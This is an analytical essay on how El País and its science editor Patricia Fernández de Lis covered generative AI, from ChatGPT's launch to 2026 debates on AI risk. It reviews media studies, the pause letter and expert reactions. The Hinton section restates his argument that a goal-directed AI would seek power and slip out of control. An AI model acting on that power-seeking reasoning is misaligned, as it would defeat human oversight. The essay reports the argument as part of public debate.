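# Patricia Fernández de Lis and El País's coverage of generative AI

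## Who Fernández de Lis is and what she says about reporting science

Patricia Fernández de Lis is a Spanish journalist who has spent most of her career covering science and technology. In 2012 she and former colleagues founded Materia, a science news site. In 2014 it became the science section of El País, the Madrid daily, with her as editor. She still ran the section in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and artificial intelligence (AI) became front-page news.

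Her section matters to people who follow the news in Spanish because, in the following years, researchers, companies and critics mostly discussed AI in English. Readers in Spain and Latin America saw their statements after an editor had decided to report them, picked a reporter and approved a headline. El País has unusual influence in that process. In *Discurso de agradecimiento en la ceremonia de entrega de los Premios*, Fernández de Lis (2021) called it the Spanish-language newspaper with the greatest prestige and circulation. She was praising her own employer at an award ceremony, but the paper does have large readerships on both sides of the Atlantic.

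Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content in response to a request. ChatGPT is based on a large language model. In her teaching guide *¿Qué son los LLM?*, Raquel Fernández, a computational linguist at the University of Amsterdam, describes such a model as a computer program that learns from very large amounts of data to generate text, using a type of artificial neural network called a transformer. During training, the program predicts the next fragment of a text, compares its prediction with the actual fragment, and adjusts its internal numbers to improve. To answer a question, it picks a likely next fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. No step in this process checks whether the text is true, which is why a chatbot can produce a false date or reference in fluent prose.

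ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. *Chatgpt* (2023), an article in the Chilean magazine Mensaje, reported that it had more than a hundred million registered users within two months, far outpacing the early growth of Facebook or Twitter. The article also said that ChatGPT wrote its answers from information on the web. This was a common shorthand at the time, but slightly wrong, because the first version wrote from patterns the model had already learned and didn't look anything up.

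### From technology reporter to founder of Materia

Fernández de Lis covered technology before she moved to science. According to *Patricia Fernández de Lis*, a biography for a forum that the Institute of Astrophysics of the Canaries (IAC) held in October 2015, she spent more than ten years on the staff of El País, where she covered new technologies and the internet and interviewed Bill Gates of Microsoft and Eric Schmidt of Google. In 2007 she joined the founding team of Público, a new national daily, as head of science. According to the biography, her section had seven journalists and filled three to four pages a day. She remembered four to six pages when Mètode, a science magazine from Valencia, interviewed her in 2013. By either figure, it was a very large science section for a general newspaper.

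Público's science team started Materia after the newspaper's print edition collapsed and they lost their jobs. Messages from readers who missed the section persuaded them to carry on alone. In her award speech, Fernández de Lis recalled their first office, the basement of an evangelical church's building in central Madrid, which they shared with a refugee aid centre. A lawyer who helped them set up the company predicted that they would be killing each other within months. The 2015 biography gives the launch date as 3 June 2012, but escepticos.es, a Spanish sceptics' site, announced the launch on the day it happened, 3 July. The announcement listed Materia's subjects as science, health, the environment and technology.

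In September 2014 Materia reached its agreement with El País, and the newspaper appointed her editor-in-chief of Science and Technology.

### Her post at El País, and how much of the AI coverage it explains

That title is the best evidence that she was ever responsible for technology coverage, including AI, but it is old. Even in 2015 it was unclear whether her section covered technology. In IAC's *The Severo Ochoa award has given an impulse to excellence in science*, an interview for the same forum, she called Materia the newspaper's science section and listed its fields as physics, biology, astrophysics, neuroscience, health and the environment, without mentioning technology. El País (2016) called Materia its science website. When Hans Cano, a student at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, interviewed her in 2021 for a degree thesis, her title was director of Materia, "sección de ciencia".

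The latest dated description of her post comes from June 2022. The European Science-Media Hub's *Science Media Days in Madrid*, an interview for a European Parliament project, introduced her as a science and technology journalist and as chief editor of a science section, so her job did not clearly include technology. El País also covered technology elsewhere. El País Retina (2020), a magazine on technology and digital business, named eight people on its editorial committee in June of that year, and she was not one of them.

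None of these profiles and interviews establishes her title from 2023 to 2026, the years that matter most for ChatGPT. In about late March 2026, GICD, a University of Murcia site that copies El País's science feed, carried her byline on a review of 171 studies of how storage damages sperm. So she was still writing for the science pages, but the byline doesn't show whether she was also running them. A masthead from any of those years would show whether she was.

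Fernández de Lis ran Materia in 2022 and wrote for the science pages in 2026. It is a reasonable guess that she also ran Materia in between, in which case she probably oversaw the science section's articles on AI. Her connection to articles in the technology pages is much weaker, because it rests on a title from 2015. Only texts she signed or words she spoke are direct evidence of her views on AI.

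### What a section editor decides

A section editor chooses which events become stories and which reporter gets each one. She can also ask for another source, change a headline, hold a piece back for a day, and argue for a good place on the home page. Readers can see very little of this in the published article, so Fernández de Lis's account of the daily routine to Hans Cano is useful.

Before the pandemic, she explained, scientific journals largely set Materia's agenda. They sent out papers in advance under embargo, on condition that nobody published before a fixed time. The papers arrived around the middle of the week, and the team went through them together and divided the work. The team aimed for about two stories a day and spent much of its time deciding whether a subject deserved one. It also tried to avoid running science stories on days of heavy political news, when they would get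 little attention.

ChatGPT did not fit this routine well. OpenAI released it as a free web product, so reporters had no embargoed paper to read beforehand and no peer review to rely on. An editor who wanted to cover it had to decide what counted as evidence: the company's announcement, the opinions of academics, or what a reporter found by trying it for an afternoon.

Fernández de Lis never decided alone how prominently a science story ran. Every morning at ten, her section, Materia, posted its main subjects on the newspaper's intranet. Sometimes Materia proposed what should go in print or on the website, and sometimes the editors above her asked for a particular story on the front page. The newspaper's director is at the top of that hierarchy. La Marea's *Pepa Bueno será la nueva directora de 'El País'* (July 2021) reported that the board had begun the process of appointing Pepa Bueno,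 a radio journalist, to the job. A science story's place at the top of the home page may therefore reflect the choices of the director's team as much as those of the science desk.

El País's opinion pages print unsigned editorials, which state the newspaper's own position, and columns and guest articles, whose writers speak for themselves. A science editor does not normally commission any of these, so a guest philosopher's prediction that AI will end civilisation, or a columnist's claim that it is a stock-market bubble, is not evidence of how Fernández de Lis's section works. Researchers do not always separate news from opinion. Andrés Ortega Garrido's chapter on ChatGPT in El País, in the volume by Osuna-Acedo, Lozano González and colleagues, covers both.

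### Her principles

In 2013 Mètode asked her what makes a good science journalist, and she said curiosity and common sense, the same as for any journalist. In 2022 she gave European Science-Media Hub nearly the same answer, adding the ability to ask the right people the right questions. She did not require a science degree either time.

In 2013 Fernández de Lis said that a reporter needs common sense to tell relevant progress from pseudoscience, bad science, covert advertising and press releases. In June 2022 she put it more bluntly, saying that if something sounds too good to be true, it probably is, and the reporter has to verify it. She applied this even to peer-reviewed journals, which she said nobody should take as "the word of God". This is slightly at odds with her remark to Hans Cano a year earlier that Materia favoured journal papers for their reliability. She seems to have meant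 roughly that publication in a journal is a reason to consider a finding, but that the reporter must still check it before the newspaper runs it.

In a speech on 11 November 2021, after Materia had won a science communication prize from the BBVA Foundation and CSIC, Spain's national research council, Fernández de Lis discussed how to report science when the honest answer is "we don't know". Journalists learn not to put conditional verbs in headlines, she said, but science journalists sometimes have no alternative. She joked that during the pandemic her team had spent more time throwing out false or unchecked information than publishing news, and had looked for synonyms of "doubt" and "uncertainty" for its headlines. She noted that both the public and newspaper directors wanted firm answers to a problem that kept changing. She recommended having a strong specialist team inside the newsroom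 that could explain why science never offers certainties.

Fernández de Lis told the European Science-Media Hub in 2022 that only the public could cure clickbait, by accepting that good information has a price and paying for a subscription. She had told Hans Cano that there was no plan B and that either paywalls worked or journalism would disappear. This is a plausible account of the incentives, but it leaves little for editors to do, and in the same interview she said that Materia did use web traffic to decide how to make its stories visible.

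She has been firmest about journalists' independence from scientists. Her tone was milder in 2013, when she said that relations with scientists were very good. Some researchers asked to revise a text or to have readers' comments deleted, but she attributed this to unease at losing control, which she said younger scientists felt less. In 2021 she complained to Hans Cano that some scientists saw journalists as mere translators of their papers and believed that they owned the article. She has said that journalists work with scientists, not for them. Materia speaks to several researchers about a study, not only to its author, and never lets scientists review the text.

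She also saw a danger peculiar to science reporting in that sources may be keen to get into the newspaper, unlike many of the people political and business reporters cover. The same is true of AI companies, which have far more money at stake, so her habit of calling researchers who had no part in the work is probably the part of her method that best suits a subject like ChatGPT.

Fernández de Lis has argued since at least 2013 that science should be in the main news. In 2015 she told IAC that it had spent too long in supplements, in articles written "by and for scientists". Part of her case is that people read it. She told Mètode that science regularly took two of the ten places on the most-read list at Público, and that an article about a European Space Agency mission still came seventh on the day Spain won the football World Cup. In 2022 she said that the most-read article in the history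 of El País was about aerosols. She chose these examples herself, and the aerosol article owed its success to a pandemic, but they count against the idea that general readers skip science.

Fernández de Lis also makes a civic argument for reporting science. Público's science team ran a column called "La ciencia es la única noticia" ("Science is the only news"), a phrase taken from the American writer Stewart Brand, who held that politics and gossip repeat themselves while science changes the world. In the 2021 speech, Fernández de Lis conceded that science may not be the only news. But she said that modern societies depend more and more on science and technology, and that citizens without good information about them are at the mercy of advances they can neither understand nor influence. The same argument applies to large language models.

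In the same speech she said that Materia did not want to make an idol of science, and that journalists must report its glories but also help people understand how it changes them and avoid its harmful effects. As an example, she cited the oncologist Siddhartha Mukherjee's warning that a constant search for early tumours could turn everyone into a permanent patient. This discussion of cancer screening is the closest any of her statements comes to the subject of AI risk.

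She has been more reserved about telling governments what to do. Twice in the 2015 interview she declined, as a journalist, to judge science policy or say what action should follow, though she added that a country cannot have a stable scientific system if its research budget rises and falls with the economy. An editor who kept to that reticence would be reluctant to sign an appeal such as the pause letter of March 2023, but the interview took place eight years before the letter and doesn't show whether she signed it.

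She made all of these statements before ChatGPT was released, and none of them mentions generative AI, AI risk or the use of AI in newsrooms. They come from only a handful of interviews and one speech, so she may have discussed those subjects since. Her principles also don't settle how she would want a reporter to treat warnings about AI. Her rule against claims that sound too good works well on a company's promises, but her principles conflict when a scientist says that AI could kill everyone. Her appeal to common sense is a reason to distrust a dramatic prediction without data behind it, while the duty to explain harmful effects and her tolerance for headlines that admit doubt are reasons to give it space.

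## What studies of the ChatGPT coverage measured

In ChatGPT's first hundred days, El País gave more space to what the program could do than four other Spanish newspapers did. Over the first year, its articles used many words for risk, mostly about cybersecurity, false information and jobs, but very few about a threat to humanity. Academics reached these findings by counting words or by content analysis, which means sorting a defined set of texts into fixed categories and counting the results. The counts cover the whole newspaper, and Fernández de Lis edited only part of it.

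### The vocabulary of the first year

Andrés Ortega Garrido, of the University of Bergamo, studied the language of El País's ChatGPT coverage for a chapter in *IA, educación y medios de comunicación* (2024), edited by Almazán-López, Cabanés-Cacho and Bumbury. He collected 40 texts, about 40,000 words, published between November 2022 and November 2023: 30 news stories, six opinion articles, three interviews and one editorial. He looked for keywords, meaning words far more common in these texts than in general Spanish, and for recurring sequences of four or five words, but did not study metaphors.

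He found the keywords with Sketch Engine, a program for analysing large collections of text, by comparing the articles with billions of words of Spanish from the web. The program's standard score adds one to a word's frequency per million words in each collection, then divides the figure for the articles by the figure for the web. "Deepfakes" (realistic fabricated video or audio) appeared six times in the El País texts, or 129.5 times per million words, and almost never in the web collection, so it scored about 130. "Algoritmo" appeared 31 times but scored only 56, because it was fairly common on the web. A high score can therefore come from just a few uses. It can also be a mistake. "Compartir" ("to share") scored 102 with five uses, which would mean that this everyday verb is almost unknown in general Spanish.

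Ortega Garrido set aside names and most English technical terms, and found more negative words than positive ones among the rest. "Ciberseguridad" appeared 20 times, "automatización" 15, "desinformación" nine and "sesgo" ("bias") eight. He concluded that security was the most common theme, with the effect on jobs another major one, and that the newspaper stressed problems but also mentioned some benefits.

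His list of themes is more convincing than his conclusion about attitude. The phrases for "advantage of artificial intelligence" and "risk of artificial intelligence" appeared three times each. "Amenaza existencial" ("existential threat") and "amenaza para la humanidad" ("threat to humanity") appeared only twice each in a year of articles, which is weak evidence for his claim that concern reached the highest level of alarm. He does not report how many articles each phrase came from, so the five uses of "retención del talento joven" ("keeping young talent") could easily have come from a single business story.

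Writers may also use some of the words Ortega Garrido classes as negative to criticize pessimists. Spanish writers generally use "catastrofista" and "agorero" ("prophet of doom") to describe somebody else's gloom. In "El documental que nos hace pensar antes de que las máquinas piensen por nosotros", on 24 November 2023, Ricardo de Querol described *Alter Ego*, a series on Spanish public television, as a dialogue between utopian and catastrophist thinking. A day earlier, in "Es urgente reconducir la estrategia tecnológica europea", the lawyer Miriam González Durántez contrasted "apocalyptics" who see only dangers in AI with utopians who see only opportunities. Neither writer was predicting a catastrophe in these sentences, yet Ortega Garrido lists "catastrofista" and "apocalíptico" among the words that point to an uncertain future.

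He treats both articles as opinion. He examined each type of text separately but found nothing especially revealing and published no separate figures. With seven opinion texts to compare with thirty news stories, he would have struggled to detect a difference. It is still unclear whether El País's reporters wrote about ChatGPT more neutrally than its columnists.

The choice of texts is another weakness. Ortega Garrido describes the 40 texts as practically everything El País published that year about ChatGPT's launch, development and consequences. But González-Arias and López-García (2023), in *Flujo de opinión en cinco diarios en los 100 primeros días*, found 47 El País texts that mentioned ChatGPT in the first hundred days alone. Ortega Garrido must have either used a narrower definition, which he does not give, or missed many texts. All five articles he quotes date from 21 to 25 November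 2023, the week after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, so they show little about how the newspaper received the launch.

### The first hundred days

González-Arias and López-García, of the University of Santiago de Compostela, collected the freely accessible articles containing the word "ChatGPT" that five newspapers published between the chatbot's launch on 30 November 2022 and 9 March 2023. They found 176: 52 from La Voz de Galicia, 47 from El País, 44 from elDiario.es, 21 from El Mundo and 12 from infoLibre. The period ended before the pause letter appeared later in March.

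They then looked for statements of opinion in every kind of article, including quotations in news stories, and recorded each viewpoint and who expressed it. For example, Paula Santolaya argued in El País on 23 January 2023 for robust legislation that would make AI an ally rather than an enemy. The researchers recorded the viewpoint that legislation was necessary, attributed it to the article's author and classified it under the topic of regulation. They grouped 530 statements into 90 viewpoints, and those viewpoints into eight topics. The table gives each topic's share of the statements.

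| Topic | El País | El Mundo | elDiario.es | infoLibre | La Voz de Galicia | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation and control of AI | 16.7% | 32.7% | 29.2% | 22.6% | 13.5% | 22.9% |
| ChatGPT's limitations | 17.7% | 17.3% | 20.8% | 24.7% | 28.1% | 21.7% |
| ChatGPT's capabilities | 25.0% | 19.4% | 10.4% | 18.3% | 19.8% | 18.6% |
| Technology industry | 12.5% | 8.2% | 12.5% | 5.4% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
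| Novelty | 10.4% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 7.5% | 13.5% | 10.2% |
| Education | 5.2% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 10.8% | 6.3% | 6.9% |
| Work | 11.5% | 7.1% | 6.3% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Journalism | 1.0% | 3.1% | 1.0% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 2.7% |

El País was the only one of the five where capabilities came first. It also had the largest share of statements about work and the smallest about education.

These differences rest on few statements. González-Arias and López-García set out to take the first 106 from each newspaper, because infoLibre's 12 articles yielded only that many. The El País percentages fit a total of 96, so its 25% for capabilities is 24 statements. It would have been 19 at La Voz de Galicia's rate. The sampling rule matters even more, because if El País's articles were as full of opinion as infoLibre's, the first 106 statements came from only about a dozen of its 47 texts. In that case, the El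 País figures describe about a quarter of its coverage, possibly the earliest quarter, since the researchers do not explain how they ordered the articles.

González-Arias and López-García also counted whose opinions appeared in the articles. In El País, the articles' own writers supplied 50.5% of the opinions, the highest share among the five newspapers. Spanish researchers supplied 20.4%, technology companies 16.1% and foreign researchers 5.4%. El Mundo relied much more on foreign researchers (40.4%), and infoLibre on Spanish ones (51.6%). González-Arias and López-García took the El País figure as a sign of confident journalists and probably of a newsroom with its own technology staff. That may be right, but they counted invited specialists and columnists as writers too, so a newspaper that ran many guest articles would get the same result.

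Fernández de Lis has said that her section consults several researchers about a finding. Researchers supplied about a quarter of the opinions in El País and more than half in El Mundo. The El País share is a little lower than that rule would suggest, but it does not show that anyone broke it. The count covers every section of the paper, and a reporter may call three researchers to check facts without quoting their opinions.

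### How El País introduced ChatGPT

The researchers pooled the wording of the viewpoints across all five newspapers, so only the proportions are specific to El País. Those proportions still give a fair idea of what its readers found in the first months.

The favourable statements praised ChatGPT's friendly conversation, correct grammar and ability to summarise and to answer questions on almost anything. Some presented it as a preview of what AI would soon do. The capabilities topic also included the view that ChatGPT could replace people in various tasks, which employees worried about their jobs would probably not see as praise. El País's high share for capabilities therefore shows how much attention it gave the topic, but only roughly how enthusiastic its coverage was.

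The most common complaints about errors were that ChatGPT made important mistakes, could not tell true from false and was an immature technology. Foreign researchers warned that nobody should yet trust it with anything important. These were sound criticisms of the first version, and El País carried a fair number of them, since limitations came second in its list. The researchers who classified the coverage put another complaint, that nobody fully understood how such systems reached their answers, under regulation, so the limitations row understates how much of the coverage was critical.

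Education received less coverage than the early alarm about cheating would suggest. Across the five newspapers, some people worried that students would pass off ChatGPT's essays as their own and lose the habit of thinking critically. Others argued that teachers could use the tool and should change how they taught. About five of these statements appeared in El País.

Work came up twice as often there. The general view in the five newspapers was that AI would take over routine tasks first, that most professions would have to adapt and that demand for AI specialists would grow. Ortega Garrido found the same two sides in El País over the full year. Its articles used "automatización" favourably when it relieved people of repetitive tasks and unfavourably when it reduced the need for workers. One of his examples is "Su próximo CEO será un robot" ("Your next CEO will be a robot"), of 21 November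 2023, in which Jaime Rubio Hancock wrote that algorithms were now arriving to threaten "our jobs".

The table has no separate row for creative work, and there is little evidence about it. Ortega Garrido noted a legal discussion about who counts as the author of a generated text. He also quoted a remark from Óscar Granados's "Hacia la disrupción creativa" ("Towards creative disruption"), of 25 November 2023, that design is one of the subjects that best hold the world together. He counted the remark as positive language in the ChatGPT coverage, although the praise is for design, not AI.

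### Tone and sources in later articles

Gómez-Calderón and Ceballos (2024), in *Periodismo e inteligencia artificial*, examined the 20 latest articles on AI from each of eight Spanish newspapers, up to 1 June 2023. El País had published its 20 since 9 May, nearly one a day. El Español and elDiario.es covered AI much less regularly, and their 20 went back to 2019 and 2020. Across the eight newspapers, the researchers found mostly straightforward news, little interpretation, a focus on possible uses and a neutral tone.

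The finding about tone needs caution because it relies on ratings by chatbots. Gómez-Calderón and Ceballos asked ChatGPT and BingChat, Microsoft's chatbot, to rate the headlines and opening summaries from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). One person coded everything else. González-Arias and López-García, by contrast, found the press rather negative and distrustful in the first hundred days. Coverage may have become less negative after that, but the two pairs of researchers also measured different things, and an article with a neutral headline can still describe many people's worries.

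The most recent figures come from *¿Quién puede hablar sobre inteligencia artificial?* (Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández, 2026), which covers 311 articles published in El País and El Mundo from January to June 2025. All had "inteligencia artificial" or its abbreviation "IA" in the headline, so the sample excludes articles whose headlines named only ChatGPT or OpenAI. Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández coded each article's framing, meaning which aspects of the subject it stressed. In the two newspapers together, 34.2% of the articles presented AI as a source of progress, 29.7% concentrated on threats and risks, 14.2% treated it as a contest between states, and only 5.5% explained how it works or how people use it. Two coders tested the categories on 30 articles and reached an agreement score of 0.87, which is good. The published figures do not show whether El País was more hopeful or more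 worried than El Mundo.

Women made up 27.6% of the people El País cited or quoted on AI and 25.5% of those in El Mundo. In the combined sample, they were 18.9% of sources in articles on technology and 40.4% in articles on education. About half of all sources came from companies and other professional work, and 31.2% from universities and research. Many of the people explaining AI to readers therefore worked in business, and some presumably had a commercial interest in the subject.

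### Why the counts cannot identify an editor's choices

Any of the 24 statements about ChatGPT's capabilities could have come from a reporter who tried the program and was impressed, an article an editor requested on what it could do, an interview in which a company executive praised it, or an enthusiastic piece by a guest columnist. The researchers would code all of these under capabilities and record the speaker, but not who commissioned the article, changed the headline or turned down a different story. Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández acknowledge this limit in their work and suggest interviewing journalists to find out how they choose sources.

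Events also lead newsrooms to cover AI more, whoever runs them. Martín Martín, Sedano and Blanco (2025), in *La evolución de la cobertura informativa sobre la inteligencia artificial*, counted items about AI on the main news programmes of TVE, Spain's public television. There were between 39 and 50 a year from 2017 to 2022, and 126 in 2023. TVE has its own editors, so a similar increase at El País would be weak evidence that Fernández de Lis's decisions caused it. Nobody has properly measured any such increase at El País. De Lara (2022), in *Retos de la divulgación de la inteligencia artificial en los cibermedios españoles*, studied 20 texts from before ChatGPT, but only one came from El País.

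The totals in Ortega Garrido and in González-Arias and López-García include opinion articles as well as news. This further weakens their link to her section, because a science desk does not normally commission opinion articles. Removing those articles and sorting the rest by section would bring the figures closer to her work, but they would still describe what the science desk published, and she was one of several people who shaped it.

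## How El País reported the warnings about AI, from 2023 to 2026

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the pause letter. Its signatories wanted every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months and to spend the time on shared safety rules. They warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". The letter had more than 27,000 signatures when MIT Sloan, the business school, quoted that phrase. The risks ranged from familiar ones, such as machines flooding the internet with propaganda, to more speculative ones, such as nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace people.

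The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released the extinction statement in late May. Fortune (2023) printed its single 22-word sentence in full. The signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune described this as a call for urgent regulation, but the sentence proposes no law, pause or other measure. That probably made it easier for Sam Altman of OpenAI to sign, since he had not been among the first signatories of the pause letter.

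Extinction rarely came up in the ChatGPT articles that Andrés Ortega Garrido collected, so it does not seem to have been a major theme in El País that year.

### Three reports of the pause letter

El País reported the letter on 29 March 2023, in an article by Manuel G. Pascual, who was still covering the subject in 2026. *Intereses editoriales en el debate sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (González-Arias and López-García, 2024) gives the article's headline, which mentions no celebrities and describes AI experts calling for a six-month brake on the "carrera sin control" ("out-of-control race") of the ChatGPTs.

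The news agency Reuters instead led with Musk on the same day. Its report, *Elon Musk y otros piden una pausa en la inteligencia artificial*, which the Peruvian outlet Latina carried, names Musk first in both the headline and the opening sentence, and the headline reduces the researchers to "others". A later paragraph names his foundation as the institute's main funder, which usefully tells readers who paid for the campaign. But the only expert Reuters quoted, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had signed the letter himself, and the report included no critic and no Spanish or Latin American researcher. On regulation, it mentioned American lawmakers, a warning from Europol and new British proposals, but not the AI law that the European Union had been debating for two years.

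El Mundo had almost a week longer to prepare its article, and it shows. Terrasa (2023) published the three-page *Cómo regular el auge de la IA* on 4 April. He began with Stuart Russell, a Californian computer scientist who had come to see his own field as a threat to humanity, and mentioned Musk only as one of the other signatories. He then turned mostly to Spanish researchers in Barcelona, Granada and Málaga, a change from El Mundo's earlier ChatGPT coverage. He also quoted a researcher in Argentina.

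The Barcelona researcher, Ulises Cortés, had signed the letter because he expected the quality of truth to fall very quickly, which would weaken critical thinking and do great harm to democracy. His reasons had little to do with superintelligence. He compared the situation to somebody leaving a thousand uncertified cars in Madrid for anyone of any age to drive without a licence.

Óscar Cordón, of the University of Granada, replied that worrying about a superintelligence now was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He also suspected that some of the companies behind the letter were losing the research race. José Ignacio Latorre, who has written a book on ethics for machines, shared the alarm but wanted lawmakers to speed up rather than scientists to slow down. The headline gave his view that stopping development is not the solution.

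Terrasa also interviewed Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher of technology, who thought the letter exaggerated and that people would find ways around a moratorium. He wanted independent audits and firm regulation. He complained that the media were more interested in people like Musk than in academics who had studied these questions for years, which was true of the Reuters report. El Mundo reported that the European proposal dated from 2021 and was still pending, and that Italy had just blocked ChatGPT under its data protection law.

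El País's headline attributed the letter to the experts, which was closer to El Mundo's approach than to Reuters's. The headline alone does not show whether Pascual quoted Spanish researchers or how much space he gave Musk.

### Nuria Oliver's case against the letter

On 3 May 2023, El País printed a guest article in its opinion pages that covered European law. It was by a Spanish expert, Nuria Oliver, scientific director of the research centre ELLIS Alicante. *La pausa en la inteligencia artificial* (2023), a notice in a Spanish paediatrics journal, also lists it as an opinion article.

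In *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence*, Oliver (2023) agreed that governing AI was a priority but objected to the letter's terms and the thinking behind it. OpenAI had not disclosed what GPT-4 could do, so nobody could say which systems were more powerful. Six months was far too short to design a system of governance, since the European Union had already spent more than two years on its AI Act.

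Oliver's main argument concerned longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. She traced the letter to this movement and to effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good. She said longtermists see progress as trillions of digital post-humans living in a vast simulation and colonising space with the help of a friendly AI. She argued that this goal can justify neglecting poverty or inequality today, as long as they do not endanger the post-human future, and that the same reasoning draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing and towards a hypothetical machine that escapes control.

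The harm she listed included the use of personal data and creative work without consent, low pay for workers who label data in developing countries, discrimination by algorithms, carbon emissions, manipulation, invented content and the power of a few companies and their owners. She proposed regulating AI intelligently, stopping abusive practices and educating the public. She also argued that the race between companies was not inevitable, because it resulted from decisions that companies had made and governments had failed to check.

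Oliver's practical objections are the strongest part of the article. The argument from longtermism is weaker, because a person can support a pause without caring about digital post-humans. Cortés, for example, signed out of concern for truth and democracy in the present. Oliver also overstated her case when she wrote that the harms on her list were absent from the letter. The signatories raised two of her complaints when they asked whether machines should fill information channels with falsehoods and wrote that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions. Her claim was better supported for the workers who label data and for carbon emissions.

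Oliver argued that the secrecy around GPT-4 made the letter's threshold meaningless. Five weeks earlier, Marcus had told Reuters that the letter was imperfect but right to seek a slowdown, partly because the big companies were becoming more secretive and so making it harder for society to defend itself. Both points can be true, and together they suggest that a workable pause would have needed compulsory disclosure first.

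### Geoffrey Hinton in El País

The day before Oliver's article, El País reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, was leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers. The report was an unsigned summary of an interview in The New York Times. González-Arias and López-García compared it with the versions in nine other Spanish newspapers. They identified six worries in the original interview: false content online, lost jobs, autonomous weapons, machines that would soon be more intelligent than people, unstoppable competition between technology companies, and a threat to humanity from later systems.

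El País reported four of the six warnings. La Vanguardia, La Razón and El Español each reported five, while El Mundo, which warned of "riesgos para la humanidad" ("risks to humanity") in its headline, reported one. Nine of the ten newspapers included the worry about machines overtaking human intelligence, but only two mentioned the threat to humanity. El País was one of three that added Hinton's correction on Twitter, where he said that he had not left Google in order to criticise it and that the company had acted responsibly.

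The New York Times had included two passages that contrasted with Hinton's position. All five traditional newspapers in the comparison, including El País, left out both. Readers of that first report therefore got a fairly full account of Hinton's fears but no opposing view.

Later in May, Hinton spoke to El País by video call. Fox Business reported that he called the pause letter "completely naive". His comment was more useful than El Español's earlier speculation that he did not sign because the letter had achieved little and some signatories were competitors of ChatGPT.

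His other answers suggest why he thought a pause was naive. He said that companies compete with each other. A company that stopped voluntarily would presumably lose ground to one that did not. He wanted companies to put as much effort into making AI safe as into developing it, but admitted that he did not know how to achieve this under capitalism. He also had little faith in American politicians, because they could not agree to keep assault rifles away from teenagers.

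Hinton also explained why he feared losing control of AI. He said that some governments would want robot soldiers, and named Vladimir Putin as a leader who would build them. Such a machine would work more efficiently if it could set its own intermediate goals. If it were also intelligent, it would find that having more power helps it reach whatever goal its makers gave it. The machine would need only a goal and the ability to plan, not malice or consciousness. The argument doesn't show how likely this outcome is, and Hinton had little confidence in his estimate that AI would surpass human intelligence in five to 20 years.

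He proposed that many talented people work on containing AI while companies are developing it, before it becomes smarter than its makers. He also wanted all governments to require labels on fake images. He praised AI's uses in medicine, new materials and forecasting floods and earthquakes.

Within one month, El País printed the views of two experts who rejected the pause letter for nearly opposite reasons. Oliver thought the signatories were worried about the wrong danger, while Hinton thought the danger was real but that a pause would not contain it.

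### Former insiders and sceptics in September 2026

Threats were already a common theme in the AI articles from early 2025 that Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández studied. The possibility of extinction became a running story in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "playing with our lives".

On 14 September, Fernández de Lis wrote about the subject herself in the technology pages. *The risks of AI, according to those who have seen it* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) reports the concerns of researchers, executives and engineers who had left OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The introduction lists these concerns as safety failures, military uses and systems that are increasingly hard to control, so the article covers both present and future dangers. The headline quotes one of the warnings: "The world is not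 ready and we are not ready".

The article is direct evidence that she was writing about AI risk in 2026 and thought the insiders' warnings worth explaining to general readers. It presents the worries as theirs, so it is not evidence that she agreed with them. Her name is not on any of the other El País articles discussed here, and they do not indicate whether she commissioned or edited any of them.

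The next day, *Are we all going to die or is it just theatrics?* (Pascual, 2026) reported the views of sceptical experts, who see no scientific evidence that AI could cause extinction. They argue that the industry exaggerates what its systems can do and uses the fear to distract from real damage. Pascual's examples are harm to users' mental health, schools and jobs, and data centres' pollution and use of water and energy. El País had covered the health effects of data centres in February 2025.

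This is close to Oliver's argument of three years earlier, with a new list of harms. In 2023 Hinton had spoken of autonomous weapons as a future danger he dreaded. Pascual now listed them among existing harms because they were already killing people in several war zones.

The claim about exaggerated abilities is hard to reconcile with news that Pascual summarised in the same article. On 8 September OpenAI had announced that one of its models had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics. The announcement came amid accusations of plagiarism, and El País reported two Spanish mathematicians' complaint that the AI would not have solved the problem without their idea. Even if the idea was theirs, a program that can finish such a proof is very capable.

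The smokescreen argument plausibly describes some companies' publicity, but it cannot settle whether the danger exists, because a company may profit from a true warning. The argument also fits people like Coxon poorly, since he gave up his job to make the warning.

Not every company sells its products through fear. El País also interviewed Pilar Manchón, senior director of research strategy at Google AI, and introduced her as someone who "radiates optimism". Briefly's *Pilar Manchon, director at Google AI*, an extract and summary of the interview, gives her view that industrial revolutions transform jobs rather than destroy them, although this one is moving much faster. The speed matters more than she allowed, because workers who may have time to retrain over a generation may have very little over a few years.

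Manchón acknowledged that AI had faults and thought that scientists who wanted the United Nations to set red lines deserved attention. She wanted developers to put security before speed while staying competitive. Those aims conflict whenever a rival is willing to release a system sooner, a problem Hinton had told El País he did not know how to solve.

### Kiko Llaneras and the ten per cent

Llaneras (2026) published the most analytical of the September articles, *Is there a 10% chance that AI will kill us all?*, on 27 September. It was written in the first person and labelled "Analysis". In 2024 he had mapped expert opinion by how far AI would advance and whether it would help or harm. He had placed himself among those who expected great advances, and was moderately optimistic. Two years later, he wrote, the consensus had moved towards "more power and more fear".

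Llaneras's title refers to Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Hours after Coxon resigned, Hubinger publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10%. Llaneras collected other estimates to check whether Hubinger's view was eccentric.

| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
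|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | Over 10% |
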